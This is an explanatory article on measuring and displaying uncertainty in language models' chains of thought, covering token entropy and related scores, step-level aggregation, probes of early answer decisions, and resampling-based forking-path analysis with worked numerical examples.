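# Showing where a language model's chain of thought is uncertain: measures, calibration and how readers use the displays

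## Chains of thought and four meanings of uncertainty

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually work through a hard question in writing before they answer it. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Some parts of it are settled, meaning the model would write much the same thing if it started again. In other parts, the model could easily have written a different word, and sometimes reached a different answer too. Several tools try to mark these uncertain places for human readers, using colours laid over the text, graphs, or a curve that runs alongside it. The tools do not all measure the same thing, because "uncertain" has at least four meanings here, which arise from how a model produces text.

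### One token at a time

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, each one a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A component called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, places the deliberate randomness in the decoder. Under controlled conditions, the model computes the same probabilities every time it is given the same text, but the decoder picks a token at random according to those probabilities.

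The decoder's best-known setting is the temperature, T, which divides every raw score before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the raw score of token i and p_i is its probability. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case with four candidate tokens, whose probabilities come out, rounded, as follows:

| Raw score of the token | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
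|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| 1.35 | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| −1.0 | under 1% | 2% | 8% |

The scores are the same in every column. The lower the temperature, the more probability goes to the highest-scoring token and the less to the others.

A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats that setting as an instruction to take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding can still produce different text on different runs, because servers process requests in batches and the size of a batch can slightly change how the arithmetic is rounded. When two tokens are nearly tied, that change can swap them, and the rest of the text then follows the new token. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a case in which a fixed prompt was run greedily on the model Qwen3-8B. In a batch of eight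 identical copies, the text departed from that of the solo run at token 58, while batches of 32 and 128 matched the solo run. One prompt shows only that this can happen. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy runs across twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. A small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of up to 9% in a common 16-bit number format, and hardly at all with 32-bit numbers. Some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of zero, as *M-GATE* (2026) notes.

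### Reasoning in writing

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) defined a chain of thought as a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps that lead to the final answer. At the time, users had to put worked examples in the prompt to get one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 16% to 47%. Today's reasoning models write a chain of thought without being asked, after training that rewards them for correct answers.

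Unless an application adds a search on top, the decoder samples the reasoning token by token like any other text, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Hydari and Iqbal warn against picturing the model as trying several lines of argument out of view and writing down the best one. When two runs of the same question draw different tokens at some point, they continue from different texts and can diverge further. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) observes that in computer code, the second run may only rename a variable, or it may use an entirely different algorithm.

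Repeated runs do not always differ, though. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) gave models a subset of its test items 20 times at each of several temperatures from 0 to 2, and the responses were highly stable throughout. The models probably assigned nearly all the probability to one response, so changing the temperature had little effect.

### A wrong year and a confident answer

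*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) shows with a small example how one token can determine a model's answer. The version here keeps the question and adds invented numbers.

Suppose that in 2024 someone asks a model who the British head of state is. Charles III succeeded Elizabeth II in 2022, so the answer depends on the date, and the model first writes the current year. It writes "2021" with probability 0.6 and "2024" with probability 0.4. After "2021", 95% of continuations end with Queen Elizabeth. After "2024", 5% do, and the rest end with King Charles. Between the year and the name, the model picks "so", "thus" or "hence", each with probability one third, and this choice doesn't affect the answer.

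Before the model writes the year, the chance that it will end with Queen Elizabeth is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, and the chance that it will end with King Charles is 0.41. Two independent runs of the question disagree about 48% of the time. In the most likely run, the model writes, "The current year is 2021, so the head of state is Queen Elizabeth." A tool that scored only the name at the end would report a confidence of 95%, even though the answer is wrong and had only a 59% chance before the model wrote the year.

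Lowering the temperature hides the model's uncertainty without resolving it. A greedy decoder always picks "2021" and so always answers Queen Elizabeth. Ten runs give the same wrong answer, and a reader who sees only the answers can't tell that "2024" had a probability of 0.4.

Bigelow and colleagues found the same thing in a real chain. They gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, a question that required identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972, and had it continue its reasoning many times from each point. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common answer until the 34th token, where the chain named Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. From then on, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Confidence was about 40% when measured at the first token and about 100% when measured at the last token of the same text.

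That is a single case, but larger tests point the same way, at least for models that answer questions about images. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) grades confidence scores on a scale from 0, where the score separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, to 1, where it separates them perfectly. On a set of visual mathematics problems, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason got 80.3% right, against 63.6% for the version that answers directly. But the grade for the most obvious confidence score, the probability of the answer's tokens, was 0.432 for the direct version and only 0.011 for the reasoning version, which made it nearly useless for spotting the remaining mistakes.

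Welch and colleagues call the mechanism implicit answer conditioning. The reasoning has already converged on an answer before the model states it, so a high probability mostly measures agreement with the reasoning. To test this on a different set of image questions, they blanked out every mention of the answer in the chain and scored the same answer again. The sorting score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model reached without reasoning, while blanking out random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The result was less clear on the mathematics problems, because removing random tokens did damage of its own. A cruder measure, the share of ten fresh runs that agree on the answer, improved with reasoning on three of the four datasets and got worse on the fourth, which asked for the breeds of cats and dogs.

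The loss is not universal. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) asked models whether an object appears in a photograph and checked whether token probabilities were more widely spread for false "yes" answers than for true ones. For a Qwen model that answers directly, the false "yes" had the wider spread in about 90% of pairings with a true one. For its reasoning counterpart, the figure was 49%, no better than chance. For GLM-4.1V, a reasoning model from another family, it was 72%. Each figure is based on between 34 and 51 false answers, so the exact values are imprecise. All the models had eight or nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

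### Four questions for one chain

If the last tokens give so little away, a display has to look further back, and then it matters what it looks for. A reader could ask four things about any place in the chain. Was the next token in doubt? Would the answer change if the model wrote the rest again from here? Is this step true? Had the model settled on an answer before writing it? The set-up of the example is enough to answer all but the last:

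| | "2021" | "so" | "Queen Elizabeth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the next token in doubt? | Yes, 0.6 against 0.4 | Yes, three options at one third each | Hardly, 0.95 |
| Would rewriting from just before it change the answer? | In 41% of runs | In 5% of runs | In 5% of runs |
| Is the step true? | No | The word claims nothing | No |

A tool that colours tokens by uncertainty about the next word would highlight "so" more strongly than "2021", because three equal options are a wider spread than 0.6 against 0.4. It would draw the reader's attention to the one choice that makes no difference. Real chains contain many such choices. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model uncertain whether to write "company" or "company's", and *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of the tokens with widely spread probabilities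 were planning tokens. Most of the rest varied only the phrasing. However, a majority of the planning tokens did have a wide spread, so such a tool would highlight most of them.

Neither kind of doubt measures whether the text is true, because the model's probabilities describe only what it tends to write. In a run that draws "2024", the year is correct, but rewriting from just before it would change the answer 59% of the time. If the model gave "2021" a probability of 0.99, it would write that year almost every time, and the year would still be false.

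A correct final answer also doesn't prove that a step before it is true. With the numbers above, 41 of every 100 runs name King Charles, and 3 of those do so despite having written "2021". Training does little to discourage this, because the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models explicitly rewards a correct final answer and not valid reasoning, as *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) points out. Whether a step counts as "true" also depends on whether it is judged against the facts or against the earlier steps. "So the head of state is Queen Elizabeth" is false in 2024, but it follows from the sentence before it, so a checker that assumes the earlier steps are correct would accept it.

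The invented numbers show that the outcome was all but fixed once the model had written "2021", several words before any name appeared. They don't show whether the network's internal state already held the name at that moment, or leaned towards one before the year was written. To find out, researchers need a probe, a small classifier they train to read a quantity from the model's internal activations.

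Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained such probes on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy multiple-choice questions, the probes could often identify the final answer near the start of the chain, well before a second language model could identify it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes were much less accurate at first and improved as the reasoning went on, which looks more like the models working out the answer as they wrote. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would call an external tool, and could sometimes decode that choice before the model had written any reasoning. In chains like these, the model may have made its decision before writing the reasoning that appears to lead to it.

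However, a successful probe can mislead. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested probes on a small model just before it mentioned a wrong candidate in its reasoning. A probe trained to identify the candidate about to be named was right 97% of the time. The same kind of probe, trained to identify the eventual answer, was right 22% of the time, with chance at 19%. A probe that seems to detect a settled decision may therefore be detecting only the candidate the model is about to name. In a second experiment, which used a different model, task and probe, the eventual answer was easier to decode than the next candidate, and Han and colleagues could not tell which of the changes was responsible.

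Even specialists use the term "forking token" for two of these ideas. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) uses it for the fifth of tokens where the model spread its probability most widely over the next word. Bigelow and colleagues use it for a token whose replacement leads to a very different outcome. In the example, "so" has a wider spread than "2021" by the usual measure, which makes it more of a fork under the first definition, but it is not a fork under the second. A legend that reads "red = unstable" would fit a display based on either definition.

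## Uncertainty about the next word

The method of marking doubt in a chain of thought that takes the least computation is to reuse the token probabilities, because a display can turn them into a score without running the model again. Several such scores exist, and they differ in which places they mark as doubtful.

### Scores for a single token

The most direct score is the token probability, p(x), where x is the token the model actually wrote. Software usually stores its natural logarithm, the log-probability. The probability of a long text is the product of thousands of token probabilities and soon becomes too small for a computer to represent, while a sum of logarithms causes no such trouble. The log-probability with its sign flipped is the surprisal, which is zero for a token the model was certain to write and grows as the token gets less likely. Perplexity averages the surprisal over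 a stretch of n tokens and then undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ_t ln p(x_t) )

A perplexity of 2 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as coin flips.

All of these ignore the tokens that the model could have written instead. Entropy takes them into account:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and ln k when k tokens share it equally, so exp(H) works as an effective number of options. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026), in *LogitScope*, a software tool that computes such scores, add the varentropy, which measures how much the surprisal varies across the possible tokens:

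V = Σ_i p_i (ln p_i)² − H²

Here are the scores for the head-of-state example, treating each name as a single token:

| Score | What it needs from the model | "2021" | "so" | "Queen Elizabeth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probability of the written token | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Log-probability | The same | −0.51 | −1.10 | −0.05 |
| Entropy (nats) | Full distribution | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
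| Varentropy (nats²) | Full distribution | 0.04 | 0 | 0.41 |

The perplexity of the three tokens is 1.74. None of the scores in the table singles out the year, the only choice that determines the answer. "So" is the most uncertain token by probability, log-probability and entropy. Varentropy is highest at the name, where the model was nearly certain. Ahmed and DeLuca's group describe high varentropy combined with high entropy as a sign that the model is undecided between distinct options, but under their formula a perfectly even split has zero varentropy.

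Token probability also differs from entropy in that it depends on which token was drawn. If a run draws "2024" instead of the other year, the surprisal is 0.92 rather than 0.51, but the entropy is still 0.67 because it is computed from all the options at that position. Entropy also depends on the temperature if the tool computes it from the probabilities the decoder used. At a temperature of 0.5, the choice of year becomes 69% against 31% and its entropy drops to 0.62. The three-way choice of wording stays at 1.10 nats at any temperature because its options are equally likely.

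Anyone who runs a model on their own computers has the full distribution. A company that serves a model over the internet may return only the few most probable tokens, or no probabilities at all. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) introduced DeepConf, a method that needs only the top few probabilities. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) gives the formula as the average log-probability of the n most probable tokens, with the sign flipped. High values mean high confidence because, when a model is sure of one token, the runners-up have tiny probabilities and therefore large surprisals, which raise the average.

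The choice of n can change which of two places counts as less certain. With n = 2, the year scores 0.71 and "so" scores 1.10, which makes the year less certain. With n = 3, and a probability of 0.001 for a third year, the year scores about 2.8 while "so" still scores 1.10, which makes "so" less certain.

### Which tokens have high entropy

Most of a long chain is predictable. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672 nats. The invented choice of year, at 0.673 nats, would fall just inside that fifth. The tokens with the highest average entropy were mostly words that connect parts of an argument, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", or introduce an assumption, such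 as "suppose". Those with the lowest average entropy were often word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

The high-entropy tokens do seem to affect the result. Lowering the temperature only at tokens above the 0.672 cut hurt the model's accuracy on AIME much more than lowering it only at the others. Raising it at the high-entropy tokens gave much better results than raising it at the others, where it could make the model write nonsense. This shows that accuracy benefits from some randomness at the high-entropy tokens as a group, but not that any particular token changed an answer.

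Because so few tokens carry the entropy, the average over a chain is a fairly crude measure. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) sorted tokens by entropy and found that the lowest 60% contributed almost nothing to the total. The average therefore mostly reflects how often the chain uses transition words. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the many low-level tokens dominate the average. The two can both be right, because the second paper counts every token outside a recognised planning phrase as low-level, which may well include an isolated "thus".

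How much of the entropy is only about wording? Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, made a list of 71 connectives, added formatting tokens, and called the whole set the scaffold. All other tokens count as content. If s is the total probability of the scaffold tokens at some position, the entropy there splits exactly into three parts:

H = H_b(s) + s·H_S + (1 − s)·H_C

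H_b(s) is the uncertainty about whether a scaffold token comes next, H_S the uncertainty about which scaffold token, and H_C the uncertainty about which content token. Papamichalis and Ruane construct a case in which the total entropy is misleading. At the boundary between two thoughts, a connective has an even chance of coming next and the choice of connective is open, but the content is nearly settled, with an H_C of 0.08 nats. In the middle of a calculation, H_C is 1.34 nats, yet the total entropy is lower than at the boundary.

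This split would fix the problem in the head-of-state example. After the year, all the probability goes to connectives, so content entropy is undefined there, and Papamichalis and Ruane exclude such positions from their rankings. The year keeps its full entropy of 0.67 nats and becomes the most uncertain position. The split would not help with a choice between "company" and "company's", because both are content words.

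In real models, the difference is large enough to change what a reader would see. When a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's output) wrote its own chains, 35% to 39% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were scaffold choices, depending on the problem set. Only 57% to 59% of the positions in that top fifth would stay there if a display switched to content entropy. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two older model families, scaffold choices made up at most 3% of the top fifth, but these models were scoring solutions they had not written. All the models had three billion parameters or fewer, so the shares may differ in larger models.

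Ignoring connectives would be a mistake, though. In the same distilled model, knowing the connective gave 0.81 nats of information about the first content token after it, more than the entropy of the choice of year. A chain is likely to take a different direction after "but" than after "so".

The high-entropy tokens do not contain the argument by themselves either. Papamichalis and Ruane had the distilled model answer school mathematics problems from half the tokens of its own chain. It got about 20% right with the highest-entropy half and 39% with a random half. Leftover copies of the answer inflated these figures. When the researchers removed those copies, the model got 8% right with the half highest in surprisal, a score that had given nearly the same results as entropy, and 12% with a random half.

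### What a high or low score can mean

High entropy has several possible causes, and the number alone doesn't show which one applies. The model may be choosing between interchangeable words, such as "so" and "thus". It may have two valid methods that lead to the same result, such as solving a quadratic equation by factoring or by the formula. It may lack a fact, such as when an obscure painter was born, and might spread its probability over thirty different years. Or it may be making a decision that the rest of the reasoning depends on, like the year in the example. A reader can ignore the choice of wording and usually the choice of method, but should look up the painter's birth year and check the decision.

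*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) colours two chains by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one correct and one incorrect, according to their token entropy. The patterns look alike, with entropy often high at possible decision points and low where the model carries out a step it has already begun. Two chains are only an illustration, but they show why a reader shouldn't expect the colouring to reveal mistakes.

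A model can also be wrong where entropy is low. Suppose a model's training data often repeats the claim that people use only ten percent of their brains. The model may write "ten" with near certainty, and the display will then give the misconception the same low-entropy colour as a correct multiplication. In the head-of-state example, a probability of 0.99 for the false "2021" would lower the entropy to 0.06 nats. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge among the limitations of their tool that a model can be confidently wrong and that high entropy may reflect a truly ambiguous question.

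One way around this is to use high entropy only to choose which positions to test. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* replaces the token at each high-entropy position and has the model continue from there, to see whether the change affects anything that matters. This can rule out harmless synonyms, but it requires many extra runs. It also misses confident mistakes, because it never tests low-entropy positions.

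### What training does to the scores

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions or to reason. This further training changes its next-word probabilities, so the same score can mean different things for two models.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the change with a branching factor, which is roughly the effective number of options per token, calculated as the exponential of the entropy averaged over the length of the text. Training that makes models helpful and safe typically cut this number by a factor of 2 to 5. Near the start of an answer, the drop could be tenfold, from 12 options to 1.2. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), which uses the same measure, suggests that this happens because the tuned model opens with a stock phrase such as "Sure", and the base model already had few ways of continuing a text in that style.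 In its experiments, a small tuned model supplied such openings to a base model with 70 billion parameters, and the results fit this explanation. Which training stage caused the largest drop depended on the training recipe and the size of the model.

Reinforcement learning often has a similar effect. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of a model's first token fell steadily during training against an automatic judge of answer quality. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy collapsed in models that learn to reason from checkable answers, and that a more severe collapse went with a worse match between a model's probabilities and how often it was right.

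Training changes how uncertain a model is more than where it is uncertain. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* compared the fifth of positions with the highest entropy in Qwen3-14B before and after reinforcement learning, and found that about 87% were the same. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* found that entropy on calculations and other routine steps fell early in training, while in several models the variety of planning phrases rose over the course of training. A coloured chain of thought could therefore show less uncertainty after training even though the model had begun to try more strategies.

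Further training doesn't always narrow the probabilities. Papamichalis and Ruane scored several related 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same written solutions. The mean entropy was 0.49 nats for the general base model and 0.45 after instruction tuning, but 0.71 for a version trained on mathematics and 0.79 for the reasoning model distilled from that version. The models had not generated these solutions, and the released versions differ in more than one respect, so this doesn't contradict the other results outright.

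This complicates the choice of a colour scale. If a display marks every token above 0.672 nats, it will mark fewer tokens after training concentrates the model's next-token probabilities, even if the model has not become more reliable. Marking the most uncertain fifth of tokens in each chain would highlight a fifth of the tokens even when the problem is as simple as 2 + 2.

### From tokens to steps

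People read reasoning in sentences, so a display may give each step a single colour. It then has to reduce perhaps twenty token scores to one, and the rule it uses can make a doubtful token disappear. Take a step of 20 tokens in which 19 have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.6:

| Rule | 20 tokens, all 0.99 | 20 tokens, one of them 0.6 | 200 tokens, one of them 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the probabilities | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
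| Geometric mean | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Lowest geometric mean over six neighbouring tokens | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Minimum | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The doubtful token barely lowers the geometric mean, and in a step of 200 tokens its effect is lost in rounding. The product drops clearly, but it also drops as the step gets longer. If 200 tokens each have probability 0.99, their product is 0.13, though none of them is doubtful. The minimum reflects the doubtful token in a step of any length, but a harmless word can lower it just as much. A step containing the "so" from the example would score at most 0.33, however probable its other tokens were. For entropy and surprisal, where high values mean doubt, the maximum corresponds to the minimum and has the same weakness.

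A sliding window, which averages over a few neighbouring tokens at a time, is a compromise. *Deep Think with Confidence* compared several such rules by keeping the 10% of chains with the highest confidence and taking a vote among their answers. Over 23 combinations of model and dataset, average accuracy was 83.9% when chains were ranked by their mean confidence, 84.4% when ranked by their lowest window, and 84.6% when ranked by their last tenth. The rule therefore made little difference when choosing between whole chains. This is weak evidence about whether a rule would point a reader to the right step, especially as the windows were 2,048 tokens long, far longer than a typical sentence.

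The effect of window length is unclear. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested a score that averages the least confident tenth of windows. On three datasets, as the windows got longer, the score first became worse at separating correct chains from incorrect ones and then improved. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the same kind of score was fairly stable across window lengths for two small models on a mathematics dataset, and that windows of 128 tokens performed best or nearly best. A tool that uses windows should at least state their length.

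Another option is to average different kinds of token separately. In *Rethinking Stepwise Model Routing*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about tables. The mean entropy of incorrect and correct steps differed by 0.14 nats in steps of ordinary prose, but by only 0.06 in steps that looked something up in the table or calculated with its contents. Their method takes one average over the tokens in a step that match the table's headers or cells, and another over the rest. Many incorrect steps had a high value on only one of these averages, which a single average over all the tokens could have obscured.

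The method then uses examples with known outcomes to convert each average into a risk of failure, and combines the risks with the formula 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂). Risks of 0.3 and 0.4 give 0.58, and one high risk is enough to make the combined risk high. Ye and colleagues built this to decide when a small model should hand over to a larger one. The risk refers to the small model's next step, not the one it has just written, so a display that used the score would have to colour the next step.

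*GUT* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) uses the most elaborate of these step scores. It scores every token, averages the scores over windows of six tokens, and takes the mean of the highest 3% of windows as the step's uncertainty. A 20-token step has only 15 windows, and 3% of 15 is less than one, so for short steps the result is presumably the score of the single highest-scoring window. The method can also use the first or last windows instead, and the token score can be the entropy, the probability of the written token, the probability of the most likely token, or the average log-probability.

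The default is the last of these, and its name is misleading. It averages over the entire vocabulary at one position, not along the text, and gives every token equal weight. At the year in the example, "2021" and "2024" would be two terms among tens or hundreds of thousands, so the score would hardly change if their probabilities moved from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1. It mainly measures how low the probabilities of all the other tokens are.

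Liang and colleagues sample ten chains for each problem, merge steps that mean the same into a graph, and compute the uncertainty of the whole problem from the graph and the step scores together. For Qwen3-4B on school mathematics, the best version of this method ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 87% of the time, where chance is 50%. The reported figure for mean token entropy was 29%, which would mean that it usually ranks incorrect answers above correct ones. But on a second measure in the same comparison, mean token entropy did clearly better than chance. One of the two results probably has its sign reversed, so the claimed lead over rival methods needs an independent check.

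Performance of the best version fell far more when it stopped merging equivalent steps than when it stopped using token scores. Most of its advantage seems to come from comparing several chains, which is impossible with a score computed from a single chain.

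## Instability of the final answer when the chain is regenerated

Comparing several chains also directly tests whether a point in the reasoning matters. In resampling, researchers cut the chain at that point, have the model write the rest again many times, and count the final answers. The share of each answer gives the answer distribution at that point. Repeating the count at every point produces a curve for each answer, and a point where the curves change abruptly is called a forking point.

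In the head-of-state example, the curve for Queen Elizabeth stays at 59% until the model writes "2021", then jumps to 95% and doesn't change at "so". Token probability and entropy both showed more uncertainty at "so" than at the year, but resampling shows more at the year.

### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues' Forking Paths Analysis starts from a single base chain, which the model writes by greedy decoding. At every position, the software lists up to ten likely tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%. For each listed token, including the one in the base chain, it keeps the text up to that point, adds the token and has the model finish the reply 30 times. A second language model then extracts the final answer from each reply.

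The answer distribution at position t is a weighted average:

o_t = Σ_w p(w | x_<t) · o_{t,w}

x_<t is the base chain before position t, w runs over the listed tokens, and o_{t,w} is the distribution of answers among the continuations that have w at that position. At the year in the example, this sum gave 59% for Queen Elizabeth. At the next position, the base chain already contains "2021", and all three connectives lead to the same 95%. The jump therefore appears one position after the token that causes it, and a display that colours tokens has to allow for this.

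The published formula also weights each continuation by its probability, which is correct when summing over every possible continuation. But sampled continuations already appear in proportion to their probability, so a plain average is enough, and weighting them again would give the likely ones too much weight.

To decide which changes in the curves are abrupt, the software reduces each answer distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the chain. It then fits a series of straight lines to these numbers and estimates, for each token, the probability that one line ends there and another begins. Bigelow and colleagues accept that a chain has a change point if at least one break is more than nine times as probable as no breaks. If a model starts out certain of answer A, switches to B and later to C, the second switch leaves the distance from the start unchanged,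 so the method misses it.

Change points concern the path that the model took. A second test, called survival analysis, concerns the paths it could easily have taken instead. At each position, the software adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that would have led to a very different answer distribution. With two possible answers, "very different" means a shift of at least 42 percentage points at the usual setting. The sum is the hazard, h_t, and the chance of getting through the whole chain without such a diversion is

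S = Π_t (1 − h_t)

In the example, the hazard is 0.4 at the year, zero at the connective and 0.05 at the name, so S = 0.6 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.57. The paper gives the formula as one minus the product of the hazards, which would equal 1 once any token had a hazard of zero. The paper's curves fall over the course of a chain, so the printed formula is presumably a mistake.

### How often the chains forked

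Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, in a version from 2023, with about 30 questions from each of seven tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do | Chains with a change point | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Work out whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice mathematics problems | 30% | 0.33 |
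| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story that ends in one of two given ways | 7% | 0.27 |

With so few questions per task, the differences between the middle rows mean little. The extremes are easier to interpret. The coin problems were easy for GPT-3.5, and its answer distribution was usually concentrated on one answer from the first word. In the last-letter task, the distribution often remained spread over several answers until the model wrote out the letters. A fork of that kind only marks where the model writes its answer.

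Other late forks are more useful. In a physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct option, but then gave the result as 9.8. It had assigned a probability of 54% to the digit 9 and 29% to the digit 8. The chain for a GSM8K problem had two forks, both at opening brackets that introduced an inessential remark. The most common answer at the start of that chain was the correct one, 21, but by the end the model was almost certain of $3,528.

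The survival figures are harder to trust. An average survival of 0.20 for the coin problems would mean that about four runs in five meet a token that diverts them towards a different answer, but in that case the model should not have looked certain at the start. Across all the tasks, Bigelow and colleagues found no correlation between a chain's survival and its number of change points, and concluded that the two tests detect different tokens.

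They also checked whether forks are simply improbable tokens. The correlation was weak and slightly in the opposite direction, and many of the clearest change points were on high-probability tokens. This is surprising because, under the formula, a token's probability limits how far it can move the answer. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.95, the alternatives had only 0.05 between them, so writing that token can't change any answer's share by more than 5 points. The 36-point jump in the example needs a token with a probability of 0.64 or less. A large jump at a single token therefore requires a fairly low probability, but a low probability doesn't guarantee a jump, since "so" has a probability of only 0.33 and changes nothing. The change points on high-probability tokens may have arisen because some of the changes in the real chains took several tokens, and because the statistical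 model placed others slightly before or after the choice responsible.

### How many continuations a curve needs

Every point on such a curve is an estimate. If the true share of an answer is 50% and a tool runs 20 continuations, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or 11 percentage points. With 200 continuations it is 3.5 points. Even if the true share is 50% at two neighbouring positions, estimates from 20 continuations each will differ by 20 points or more in over a quarter of cases, so the curve will appear to have many forks that are only chance error.

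Forking Paths Analysis reduces this noise by sampling each likely token separately. With 30 continuations after each of the two years, the standard error of the 59% in the example is 2.9 points. Sixty ordinary continuations from just before the year would take the same compute but have a standard error of 6.3 points, because the number containing each year would also vary by chance.

The method is still expensive. Analyzing one GPT-3.5 chain took about a million tokens, which cost about two dollars at the time. Bigelow and colleagues found that 10 to 20 continuations per token gave nearly the same number of change points as 30, but the results from 30 were themselves noisy, so this agreement is weak evidence that fewer continuations are enough.

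In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) ran a much stronger experiment, using 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with eight billion parameters each. They resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model, at every token, and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 at every sentence. With 200 continuations for each likely token at each position, the experiment used 1.77 billion tokens, almost nine million per chain. For two questions, they collected 1,000 continuations per likely token.

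With that many continuations, the curves became smooth, staying flat or drifting slowly for long stretches between sharp breaks. The disagreement between independent sets of continuations fell almost exactly as the inverse square root of the number of continuations, with a measured exponent of −0.49 compared with the theoretical −0.5. Most of the fluctuation in a curve estimated from only a few continuations is therefore sampling noise, and a reader who takes each dip as a sign of uncertainty is misreading the curve.

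If neighbouring positions mostly have the same answer distribution, their continuations can be pooled. The smoothing method in *Forking Fast* first looks for breaks, then averages neighbouring positions between the breaks but never across one. It chooses its own settings by testing how well they predict continuations it has held back. The gain, expressed as a multiple of the number of continuations, was large for small budgets and nearly vanished for large ones:

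| Continuations at each position | Llama, every token | Llama, every fourth token | Reasoning model, every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1× | 5.0× | 4.9× |
| 30 | 7.3× | 3.3× | 3.1× |
| 100 | 1.6× | 1.0× | 1.1× |

Thirty smoothed continuations at every fourth token were thus about as accurate as 99 without smoothing.

These figures are averages over whole chains, and the answer distribution changes little over most of a chain. Near a fork, the effect of smoothing depended on the fork's size. Smoothing helped where the answer distribution moved by at least 10 points, but the advantage was gone at 15 points. At 20 points, a size that occurred in 21 questions, the smoothed curve was slightly worse than the raw one. A display most needs to be accurate at these large forks, such as the 36-point jump in the example. Skipping positions also increases error most near forks. With 30 continuations,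 the error there rose from 0.07 when the tool resampled every fourth token to 0.16 when it resampled every sixteenth. It then levelled off because the tool was missing the fork altogether.

The method's uncertainty estimates are also unreliable. Its 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time, but they did so only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop the method. The paper recommends using only the central estimates. Showing the intervals as a shaded band around the curve would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

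Several conditions limit the result. The continuations were short, with at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for the reasoning model, while current reasoning models can write far more. The answers were all multiple choice, with a fifth category for everything else, and at least one apparent fork was the point where continuations stopped reaching any answer. The paper discloses that an autonomous AI agent did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. The paper also reports a problem for anyone who builds such a tool. Under some conditions, the change-point library `ruptures` replaces the user's error measure with its own without warning.

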